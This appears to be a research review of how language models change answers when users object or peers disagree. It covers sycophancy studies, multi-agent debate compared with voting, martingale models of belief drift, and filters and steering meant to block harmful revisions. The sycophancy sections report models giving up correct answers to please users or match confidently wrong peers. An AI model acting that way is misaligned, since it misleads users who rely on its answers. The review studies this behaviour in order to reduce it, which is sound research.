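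Longer replies made changes of answer much more informative for Qwen3-4B, a small model. With at most 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With at most 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. The AUROC of a change as a warning of error rose from at least 0.52 to at least 0.65. The objection may have contributed little to this improvement, though. The models gave their first answers without any reasoning, and Lee did not test what the same room to reason would achieve without an objection.

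Lee also looked inside the models for a general tendency to change answers. Lee trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. When the limit cut replies short, the classifier did better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67 for Qwen3-4B. With full replies, the AUROC fell to between 0.41 and 0.49. A single tendency to change answers therefore seems to drive both good and bad revisions when models cannot finish reasoning.

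### Thirty right answers out of thirty

A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they then showed the model a discussion in which every other agent confidently gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

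Drift cannot explain a fall of that size. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly would get it right 30 times in a row only about 4% of the time.

Repeated sampling measures firmness only coarsely because it saturates. A model that gives an answer with 99% probability has about a 74% chance of repeating it 30 times, and a model that gives it with 99.9999% probability will almost always do so. Both can score 30 out of 30, but their log odds are 4.6 and 13.8, so overturning the second model's answer takes three times as much contrary evidence. Thirty identical replies show that an answer is stable when nobody objects, but not how much opposition it would survive.

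Giving way to the panel may have been rational. Suppose a model's most consistent answers to two-option questions are right 90% of the time. If five independent peers, each right 70% of the time, all choose the other option, the chance that the model is right falls from 90% to 12%, so it should switch. Copies of one model would be much weaker evidence because they share mistakes. The pilot included only right answers, so it cannot show whether the model would have given up consistent wrong answers even more readily.

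Xu and colleagues propose checking what else the model knows about the subject. For each question they wrote about eight related ones, such as whether the person named in the answer worked in a certain field. Their neighbour-consistency score is

score = share of correct replies to the main question × geometric mean of the shares of correct replies to the related questions

If a model always answers the main question correctly and gets three related questions right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time, its score is 0.71.

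Among questions that the models had answered with perfect consistency, opposition reduced accuracy less on those with high scores. For the Qwen3 model, accuracy fell by 17.6% on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8% on the 35% with the lowest. The other three models showed the same pattern. These falls are much smaller than in the pilot. Even when the whole panel was wrong, the same Qwen3 model answered 81% of the high-scoring questions and 62% of the low-scoring ones correctly, so the pilot's 33.8% is a poor guide to how models respond to wrong majorities in general.

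Part of the advantage may come from familiarity, because high-scoring questions tended to concern better-known and easier facts. An observer who doesn't know the correct answer cannot calculate the score as Xu and colleagues define it, because they built the related questions from that answer.

### Beliefs with and without support

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) propose a way to measure how stable a model's belief is without knowing whether the belief is true, although they trained their instruments on labelled statements (*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*). A model may assign equal probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". If it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable than its belief about Paris.

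The stability of a belief is the share of the model's other acceptable claims that leave the belief's probability above the threshold for belief when the model takes them as given. A claim is acceptable if the model does not positively disbelieve it. If a belief stays above the threshold under 45 of 50 such claims, its stability is 0.9. Dies and colleagues estimated the probabilities with classifiers applied to the model's internal activity. A belief's own probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability.

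They then paired beliefs of almost equal probability but different stability, challenged each one three times in conversation, and recorded how much the model's probability for its initial judgement changed at each step. They tested 12 models on three subjects: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%), the probability changed more, on average, for the less stable beliefs.

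The effect is small and uncertain. The typical difference in movement was between 0.01 and 0.03 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations. Movement in either direction counted, including when a belief grew stronger under challenge.

If the finding holds, revision size carries some information that the model's stated probability does not. It reflects how well a belief fits with the model's other beliefs, which can all be wrong together. Dies and colleagues point out that a false belief that resists all counterevidence would be highly stable.

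### The same advice can help one model and harm another

How firm a model should be depends on how well it would do alone. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, express this as the reliability a source needs before consulting it is worthwhile:

required reliability = (G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

G is the model's accuracy without any suggestion, P₊ its accuracy after a correct suggestion and P₋ its accuracy after a wrong one.

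| Invented model | G | P₊ | P₋ | Required reliability | Accuracy with a source that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 83% | 0.84 |
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 8% | 0.61 |

The source lowers the strong model's accuracy by 6 points but triples the weak model's, so no fixed rule about whether to trust it suits both models.

Kawada and Kellis found such reversals in arithmetic. On problems that a model almost never solved alone, a wrong suggestion close to the correct answer raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because such a suggestion still contains part of the solution. On problems that a model usually solved, the same kind of suggestion cut accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4%.

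They also measured how much weight models give to their own initial view:

final log-odds = k × initial log-odds + effect of the suggestion

The exponent k determines how much a model's initial odds count when it revises its answer. It is 1 for an ideal reasoner and was between 0.20 and 0.65 across nine models. With k = 0.4, initial odds of 100 to 1 count as only 6.3 to 1, and odds of 4 to 1 count as 1.7 to 1, so a 25-fold difference in initial odds shrinks to less than 4-fold. This makes it harder to tell from a revision how confident the model was.

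Models sometimes yield even when they can recognise that a suggested answer is wrong. In logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, models that had correctly rejected a wrong solution in a separate check still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was suggested to them.

Suggestions that match a model's own usual mistake are especially persuasive. Gemma 4 31B accepted its most common wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 6% for other wrong answers about as far from the truth. A peer with correlated errors is thus the one most likely to talk such a model out of a right answer. (The models in these experiments did not commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion, so the figures measure adoption rather than revision.)

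### Where the two faults come from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is training that rewards a model for replies people prefer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) documented the behaviour in five assistants. Saadat and Nemzer recount that people and automated graders sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one, and that optimising for those preferences made models less truthful.

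More recent evidence suggests that much of the cause arises before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Developers first train a base model on large amounts of text, then fine-tune it to imitate sample replies, and then train it on preferences. One test measured how often a model changed a right answer to a wrong one when a user argued against it.

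| Model | Base | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Across this test and two others, which concerned opinions and personal advice, preference training raised sycophancy in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

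The high rates for base models seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, who found that base models mostly keep a right answer after a bare objection and that capitulation appears in post-training. But Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations, which a base model may treat as evidence. In both studies, preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to capitulate and an OLMo model more likely to, so its effect is not uniform.

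Training can also make a model stubborn. It may enlarge the model's gaps without a matching gain in accuracy, or teach the model to resist pressure so thoroughly that it resists evidence too. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep right answers when a user merely insisted on a wrong one. On a fact-checking task, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of giving in to pressure fell by 32.9 points, but its rate of correcting wrong answers after reading a relevant reference note fell by 53.7 points. The training reduced yielding in 12 combinations of model and task, and 9 of those showed some loss of this kind.

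### Reducing both faults together

Ma and colleagues then trained the models both to keep right answers under pressure and to correct wrong ones when given evidence. On a test of common misconceptions, this made Llama 3.1 8B yield to pressure 20.8 points less often and accept evidence 11.9 points more often. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and task, joint training did not improve both behaviours. The evidence came as notes that always supported the correct answer, so a model that believed every note would have scored perfectly on accepting evidence. Ma and colleagues did not test whether the models could reject misleading notes.

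Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained models with separate rewards for resisting pressure and for following evidence. They gave a model one of two passages that supported opposite conclusions, together with a claim from a supposed authority. The model was rewarded for answering as it would have done from the same passage without the claim, so it could not earn the reward simply by refusing to change its answer. They report that all five models they trained shifted less under pressure and responded more clearly to the passages. The same program supplied the rewards and scored these results, which may make them look better than they are. In a separate benchmark with different kinds of pressure, one form of sycophancy fell by up to 17 points. An earlier study, *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025), also describes post-training that makes models resist pressure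 more while still responding to valid corrections.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that needs no training. The model identifies which words in a prompt express pressure and which carry information, and the software then reduces the influence of the pressure words on the answer and increases that of the informative ones. When a user's claim and a passage supported different answers, the method cut how often Qwen3.5-9B followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5% and raised how often it followed the passage from 44.0% to 58.2%. However, the passages were deliberately false, and a model that kept a true answer against one of them counted as stubborn. The gain therefore shows that the model followed documents more often, not that it judged evidence better.

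Interventions that only make a model firmer can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Xu and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer whatever text surrounded the question. Its accuracy on newly learned facts under misleading pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary methods. Xu and colleagues warn that the same technique could make false information harder to correct. Lee altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B so that it stopped abandoning right answers, but its rate of correcting wrong answers fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy did not change.

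Lee also tried making the model firmer only when a classifier predicted that its first answer was right. The classifier separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points. When Lee used the answer key instead of the classifier, the gain was 6.9 points.

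## What does revision do to a group that debates for several rounds?

Several rounds of debate usually bring a group of language models to agreement, but the agreed answer is rarely much more accurate than a simple vote on their first answers. Debate works better when models with right answers have more influence than models with wrong ones, but ordinary debates do little to create that difference.

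### The original procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later work on multi-agent debate follows. The agents are copies of one model, and they first answer separately. Each copy then receives the others' full replies, including their reasoning, and is asked to use them as advice and update its answer. By the end, the copies almost always agree. The main tests used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds.

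| | One copy | One copy reviewing its own answer | Vote of three copies | Debate between three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |

Each test had only 100 problems, so debate's four-problem lead over voting in school mathematics could be chance. The lead in arithmetic is less likely to be chance, though the debate also used at least twice as many replies as the vote. In some debates, all the copies started with wrong answers and finished with the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have produced.

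Du and colleagues also noticed that prompts encouraging the copies to trust their own solutions slowed agreement but seemed to lead to better final answers. When every copy gave the same fact at first, it was very hard to persuade one of them to change it. The researchers therefore suggested that "ease of persuasion" might measure a model's confidence, but they did not test the idea.

### Voting does most of the work

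Choi, Zhu and Li compared debate with voting in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy when every copy saw all the others' replies.

| Model | One copy | Vote on first answers | Two rounds of debate | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

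Qwen's entire accuracy gap between voting and two rounds of debate comes from arithmetic, where voting got 99% of the problems right and debate got 76%. On the other six sets, the two methods tied at about 73%. Llama did worse with debate than with voting even when arithmetic is excluded. For both models, longer debates were less accurate than short ones.

### Why an even-handed debate gains nothing

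Choi, Zhu and Li explain these results with a model in which each agent keeps a tally of evidence for every option. The agent's probability of picking an option equals that option's share of the total. An agent with 6 points for the right option and 4 for a wrong one answers correctly 60% of the time.

After each round, the agent adds one point for every answer it has seen, including its own. If five agents all start with this tally, each sees three right answers and two wrong ones on average, so its expected belief in the right option is

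(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.60

which is where it started. In a lucky round all five answers are right and the belief rises to 11/15, or 0.73. In an unlucky round all five are wrong and it falls to 6/15, or 0.40. The lucky and unlucky rounds cancel out on average. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, because the expected amount after the next bet equals the amount now.

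A debate that is fair in this sense can still make the group less accurate. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on two-option questions, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. Suppose they then debate until they all agree, and the average agent is still right 60% of the time. The group's single answer is then also right 60% of the time. The extra 8 points came from the agents' independence, which the debate removed.

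In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat across rounds, as the theory predicts. Qwen's arithmetic results fit the theory less well. After five rounds, the group was right 67% of the time, compared with 81% for a single copy, so something other than neutral drift probably made the group's answers worse.

The result depends on several assumptions. Each agent's belief must match the average belief of the agents it hears from, which holds for identical copies that all see one another. Agents must count every answer equally, however good the argument for it, and never recheck the problem themselves. They must also choose from a fixed set of options. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover tasks such as creative writing, where there are no options to count and quality varies continuously.

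### What changes if right agents are firmer

Even if the agents differ, their average belief stays flat as long as they all see one another and have tallies of the same total size. Agents with larger tallies revise their beliefs less, because four new points change a tally of 16 much less than a tally of 4. The group's average can therefore improve if the agents with more accurate beliefs also have larger tallies.

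Let p be an agent's belief in the right option, m the group's average belief, and w the share of the gap to that average that the agent closes. Its expected change is w(m − p). Averaging this over the group gives

change in average belief = −covariance of w and p

The covariance is negative when agents with better beliefs move less, so the average rises.

Suppose two agents start with a belief of 0.8 and two with 0.4, so the average is 0.6.

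| Share closed by the better agents | Share closed by the worse agents | Better agents' new belief | Worse agents' new belief | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

Becker, Brackbill and Centola proposed the same mechanism for their human networks, but for estimates instead of beliefs. The gain shrinks as the agents converge. In the second row, another round with the same shares would add about 2 points instead of 3.

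Choi, Zhu and Li used the answer key to stop any agent from changing a right answer. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 83%, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate and 77% for the initial vote. Nobody could use this method in practice, but it shows how much a group could gain if agents with right answers kept them and agents with wrong answers stayed open to persuasion.

They also tried two rules that need no answer key. Under one, agents that agreed with the previous round's majority kept their answers. Under the other, each agent adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. After five rounds these rules reached 75% and 76%, so they prevented most of the damage from debating but did not beat the initial vote. The majority is only a rough guide to which agents are right, and the initial vote had already used it.

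### Debate compared with thinking alone

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) included a control to separate the effect of peers' replies from drift. In it, the same agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. Each group had three copies of one small model. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge, moral judgement and safety, and 1,700 had a reference answer.

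| | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after three rounds of debate, compared with the initial vote (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with thinking alone (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Groups that went from a 2–1 split to unanimity and chose the initial majority's answer | 76% | 73% | 83% |
| Initially divided groups that were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
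| The same after twelve rounds of thinking alone | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

Llama's gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. The increase in shared errors was larger and appeared in all three models. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups unanimously settled on that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama without communication.

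If a divided group of three always adopted the answer of one member chosen at random, the initial majority would win two thirds of the time. The observed rates are only 6 to 16 percentage points higher. For Qwen and Gemma, the majority won about as often in groups that ended up right as in groups that ended up wrong, so debate did not favour correct majorities. Llama groups were somewhat more selective, overturning the initial majority in 36% of the groups that ended up right and 20% of those that ended up wrong.

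To measure how much independent evidence remained, Batra and colleagues calculated the effective number of voters:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2r)

where r is the correlation between the agents' correctness. Three agents that err independently count as three voters, while three that are always right or wrong together count as one. On questions that had initially divided the group, twelve rounds of debate left between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after thinking alone. An observer who sees three debaters agree therefore has little more evidence than one debater's answer would provide.

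Most of the revision happened in the first round of debate, after which 90% of Qwen groups, 70% of Llama groups and 88% of Gemma groups never changed another answer. An observer who wants to learn from revisions would therefore have to rely mainly on the first one. In the human networks, by contrast, the second revision was more closely related to initial error than the first was.

An agent's stated reasons also may not explain why it revised. The researchers interrupted agents just after they had read their peers' replies, before they wrote any reasoning, and forced them to choose an answer. Among the Qwen agents that went on to change their answers, 65% already chose the new one, compared with 22% when agents thought alone. Llama and Gemma also showed a difference in this direction, though Llama's was smaller.

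Even so, the agents responded to more than the number of votes. For Qwen, a peer's reasoning with the final answer removed had about twice as much effect as the answer alone. All three models also gave a peer's reply more weight when it was labelled as the agent's own earlier reply, consistent with the preference for its own answers that Kumaran and colleagues found in an earlier Gemma model. Both effects violate the assumption that every answer counts equally, but they don't guarantee that right answers count for more.

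### When debate breaks up a majority

Debate can also break up a majority. In *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026), three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered about 500 questions from each of two medical tests and then debated for one round. After the debate, the share of questions without a majority answer had risen from 0.4% to 15.2% on one test and from 5.6% to 14.2% on the other.

The accuracy of the group's vote changed by only 0.4 points on the first test and not at all on the second. Such small changes are surprising if the copies really chose different options on one question in seven, so some of the lost majorities may reflect replies without a readable final answer. Unreadable answers are a common problem in debate experiments. Batra and colleagues found that a limit of 512 tokens cut off between 28% and 50% of one model's replies before the final answer. With Llama 3.3 70B,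 only 2% of questions lacked a majority after debate, so majorities are not lost this often with every model.

When the copies agreed, their explanations contradicted one another less often after the debate but also became slightly less similar. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion. The fall in contradictions is uncertain because their measure left out the questions without a majority, which were probably harder. When they assumed the worst about those questions, contradictions rose. The explanations also covered a smaller share of the reasoning steps that medical experts had listed, 8.6 percentage points less than the explanations of copies that never debated.

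They then changed the instructions so that each agent had to name a medical fact in support of every claim and say whether it agreed with specific claims by others. An agent could change its answer only if it saw better support for another answer or found an error in its own reasoning. The share of questions without a majority fell back to 0.4%, and the agents' explanations became much more alike. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower with Qwen and 6 points lower with Llama, although both differences could be due to chance.

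Such experiments are hard to compare. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that each debate involves about a dozen design decisions that affect one another, many of which researchers leave unstated. Differences in models and prompts could easily explain why debate unified the groups in one experiment and split them in the other.

### Mixing agents that yield with agents that resist

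A developer can also directly instruct agents how firmly to hold their answers. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent one of eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker" that valued independent reasoning to a "peacemaker" that sought agreement even if that meant being less accurate. The agents were copies of Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

On a test of common sense, when debating agents without personas began with different answers and at least one was right, pairs failed to agree on the right answer 80% to 86% of the time, and groups of three failed 43% to 52% of the time. These figures include groups that kept disagreeing.

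Settings in which agents abandoned right answers more often also had higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.90. This figure overstates the evidence for a causal link, because the two measures partly count the same events. Another language model assigned the scores by reading the conversations, and its instructions treated changing an answer to match others without independent reasoning as a sign of sycophancy.

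Pairs of peacemakers generally did worst. Yao, Shang and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, but their results support this only weakly. On the common-sense test, two Qwen agents scored 83.6% without personas and 83.9% with the best of 45 persona combinations. A Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent scored 81.0% without personas and 82.1% with the best of 81 combinations, a pair of troublemakers. Picking the best of that many combinations would produce small gains by luck alone. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5%, higher than any of these pairs.

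The small gains make sense because a persona makes an agent equally firm whether it is right or wrong. In the formula for average belief, such instructions change how much of the gap to its peers each agent closes, but they don't link that share to the agent's accuracy.

### Debates that beat a vote

The best evidence for debate comes from experiments that give right answers an advantage. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two changes to debate in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. For diverse starts, they drew ten answers from a model and began the debate with the five that differed most. For calibrated confidence, they trained the model to score its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10 and to make good use of its peers' scores. The training rewarded high scores on right answers and low scores on wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of questions, with five agents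 and five rounds.

| Model | Vote on first answers | Ordinary debate | Diverse starts | Trained confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 70.3% | 74.9% | 75.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 66.7% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 70.8% |

With both changes, debate beat the vote by about 2 points overall and was at least slightly better on every set of questions. It also led by 1 to 6 points on the two sets kept out of training. The comparison favours debate somewhat, because the vote used an untrained model and only five answers. To isolate the effect of confidence, Zhu and colleagues also trained models to pick the best answer without rewarding calibrated confidence scores. Starting from diverse answers, Qwen reached 74.0% and Llama 70.0% with this training, so the confidence scores added about 2 points for Qwen and 1 for Llama.

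Diverse starts help by making it more likely that at least one of the five opening answers is right. That chance rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Confidence scores help by changing how much influence each answer has. Zhu and colleagues prove that if confident answers are more likely to be right and agents weight answers by confidence, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. Firm agents help in a similar way, but they do so by keeping their own right answers, while confidence scores help agents with right answers persuade others.

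Models respond to signs of a peer's reliability. Batra and colleagues found that describing a peer's record on similar questions as strong or weak affected all three models more than describing the peer as a professor or a member of the public. A group could benefit from this if the descriptions of its members' records were accurate.

Differences between agents can help too. When Choi, Zhu and Li assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist to copies of Qwen, debate scored 84% on professional medicine questions, compared with 82% for voting. With a different set of roles in school mathematics, however, voting scored 94% and debate 89%. In the jar and forecasting experiments, only groups that mixed different models improved.

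Another approach is to train agents to judge what they read. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of its own solutions to mathematics problems, which often disagreed, and rewarded it for ending with the right answer. They report that this training improved debates across several models. It also improved the models' accuracy when they worked alone, so better first answers account for some of the gain. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) instead proposes that one leader control the answer while the other agents only criticise it. This removes the symmetry that the martingale theorem needs, but the group still depends on the leader to tell good criticism from bad.

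Even agents with good judgement gain less from each successive round. Liu, Chen and colleagues extend the tally model by letting each agent add points of its own after judging its peers' arguments. Suppose an agent starts with a tally of 10 and adds 5 points per round, giving the right answer half a point more than its current belief would. Its expected belief in the right answer rises by 0.5/15, or 3.3 percentage points, in the first round, then by 2.5 and then by 2.0. The agents' answers also become more alike, so a vote between them adds less each round. Together, these effects can explain why accuracy often peaks after a round or two and then declines.

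## Can a system tell its good revisions from its bad ones?

A system can tell its good revisions from its bad ones only as well as it can tell whether its first answers were right. Language models usually judge their first answers better than chance but far from perfectly, so a filter that blocks harmful revisions will usually block some beneficial ones too.

### Why a filter has to judge the first answer

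A developer might want to let a model revise its answers after seeing its peers' answers, but undo the harmful revisions. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, shows that this requires identifying which first answers were right. When a question has one right answer, changing an answer is harmful if and only if the first answer was right, so among changed answers, a score that detects harmful revisions detects right first answers equally well. A filter that uses only the model's own signals, such as its confidence, is therefore limited by how well those signals distinguish right first answers from wrong ones.

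In one of Hu's trials, Qwen 2.5 7B explained correctly that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. Three peers then chose the opposite answer, and the model switched to it. A filter could block that change only by detecting that the original explanation was right.

This part of the argument relies only on logic, so it holds for any model. How tightly it limits a filter depends on how well models can predict whether their own answers are correct.

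### What the models' own signals revealed

Hu gave four small open-weight models multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Each model answered, read a short summary of several peers' answers that always disagreed with its own, and then answered again. For each test, the table gives one AUROC for how well the best signal separated right from wrong among all first answers, and another for how well it separated harmful revisions from other changes.

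| Model | ARC, all first answers | ARC, changed answers only | TruthfulQA, all first answers | TruthfulQA, changed answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Two other model families fell within the same range of 0.64 to 0.89. In seven of the eight comparisons, filtering revisions was no easier than judging first answers. The exception, Gemma on ARC, is based on 35 changes, compared with 53 to 143 for the others. Hu calls this limit "the wall", but the figures measure only the signals tested, so a better signal could exceed them.

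Several attempts to find a way to tell good revisions from bad ones failed. A filter set to catch about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones, and it did no better than confidence alone. A classifier that read the model's internal activity scored 0.81 to 0.83. A measure of how much the model's answers varied when it was asked the same question repeatedly scored between 0.53 and 0.71, and raising the number of repetitions from 6 to 24 barely helped.

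Combining three signals (stated confidence and two measures based on the model's probabilities) lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.05 compared with the best single signal. This test used only two very small models and 120 questions at a time, and all three signals came from a single reply. Signals from separate attempts can complement each other much better. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) combined stated confidence with agreement between two attempts at the same question. In mathematics, the AUROC was 0.71 for one attempt's confidence, 0.73 for the average confidence of both attempts, and 0.84 for the combination. The combination also raised the AUROC by about 0.06 in science and in the humanities.

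Hu trained a classifier on the words Qwen 2.5 7B used to justify 452 changes, but it separated harmful changes from the others no better than guessing (AUROC 0.46). Reasoning text can be more informative in other settings. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked models whether they could answer a question, then trained a simple classifier on the question and what the model wrote while deciding. On legal questions, the classifier predicted Gemini Flash's success with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model's own prediction. They did not study revisions, where the model's text may only justify a switch that was already settled.

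### How useful is an imperfect filter?

A filter can still be useful when its AUROC is well below 1. Suppose 600 of 1,000 changed answers went from right to wrong and the other 400 from wrong to right. For the table, suppose also that the filter's scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and that it accepts bad revisions at the same rate as it rejects good ones.

| Filter | Harmful revisions left | Beneficial revisions left | Net gain in right answers |
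|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | −200 |
| AUROC 0.64 | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| AUROC 0.75 | 190 | 273 | +83 |
| AUROC 0.89 | 116 | 323 | +207 |
| Perfect | 0 | 400 | +400 |

Rejecting every revision would give a net gain of zero, so the filter at the bottom of Hu's range is no better than ignoring the peers. The filter at the top achieves about half the net gain of a perfect filter. The mix of harmful and beneficial revisions is the same in every row, so these differences come from the quality of the filter, although Hu writes that whether filtering raises accuracy depends entirely on the mix.

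Filtering helps less when questions have more than two options, because a change from a wrong answer can lead to another wrong one. Hu counts all such changes as beneficial. If half of the 400 changes in the example landed on another wrong option, the filter with an AUROC of 0.89 would gain only 46 right answers. The filter with an AUROC of 0.75 would lose 53, so the developer would do better to ignore the revisions or set a stricter cutoff.

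### Adjusting the model from the inside

A developer might prevent harmful revisions by making the model trust its correct answers more. Hu tried this with steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. The pattern was the average difference between the model's activity when it was right and when it was wrong. Adding more of it should make the model more inclined to trust its first answer, and subtracting more should make it less inclined.

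The table shows how steering changed the rates at which two models abandoned their first answers on ARC, in percentage points.

| Steering strength | Llama 3.1 8B, right answers | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong answers | Qwen 2.5 3B, right answers | Qwen 2.5 3B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.3 | −0.5 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| +1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −7.4 | −4.7 |
| +2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| +4 | −7.5 | −3.8 | −63.1 | −30.3 |

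Hu concludes that steering affects how often a model revises but not which answers it revises. At moderate strengths, the two rates stayed within a few points of each other. But neither rate moved much for Llama, so its result is little evidence about whether steering could separate them.

Qwen's results at high steering strength don't fit the conclusion so well. Without steering, the model abandoned 96% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones, so a change was almost no evidence that the first answer was wrong. At the highest steering strength, it abandoned about 33% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The AUROC for using a change to detect a wrong first answer therefore rose from 0.51 to about 0.67. Hu acknowledges the difference but does not consider it a usable filter, because steering also prevented many beneficial revisions. A selectivity ratio of about 2 is also too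 low to make revising worthwhile for a model whose first answers are mostly right.

Steering had no comparable effect on Llama. At the highest strength in either direction, it made a larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, abandon more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Hu also tried a steering pattern from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into features, and again found no useful separation between good and bad revisions in Llama.

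Lee's experiments, in which steering suppressed good and bad revisions together, suggest the same. Steering only the answers that a classifier judged right worked better with Qwen3-8B than with the smaller Qwen3-4B. Accuracy rose by up to 1.0 point, compared with the 1.5 points that steering with the answer key would have gained.

### Groups that start out wrong

If no agent can reliably reject its own bad revisions, a group of similar agents may be unable to recover from a shared mistake. Hu simulated groups of 6 to 24 agents that answered a question and then revised their answers for three rounds. The ranges below cover the different runs.

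| | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that started mostly right and ended right | 71–100% | 94–100% |
| Groups that started mostly wrong and ended right | 0–32% | 0–36% |
| Hard questions on which the group settled on a confident shared error | 25–55% | 5–18% |

A simple model predicts where the outcome tips. Let p be the share of agents that start right, and m the share of wrong agents that choose the same wrong option. If each agent adopts the most popular answer, weighted by confidence, the right answer and its main rival are tied when

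p = m × r × (1 − p), which gives p = mr / (1 + mr)

where r is the wrong agents' average confidence divided by the right agents'. Hu measured m at about 0.61 and r at about 0.95, which puts the tipping point near 37%. The right answer can win with less than half the group because the wrong agents do not all agree. In a group of ten, four right agents outnumber the three or four of the six wrong ones that share an answer. The simulated groups did switch from ending wrong to ending right near this point.

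But a plain vote on the first answers would switch between right and wrong at almost the same point. The simulations therefore show that revising failed to correct a wrong majority, not that it created one. This is consistent with the martingale argument that an even-handed debate leaves average accuracy unchanged.

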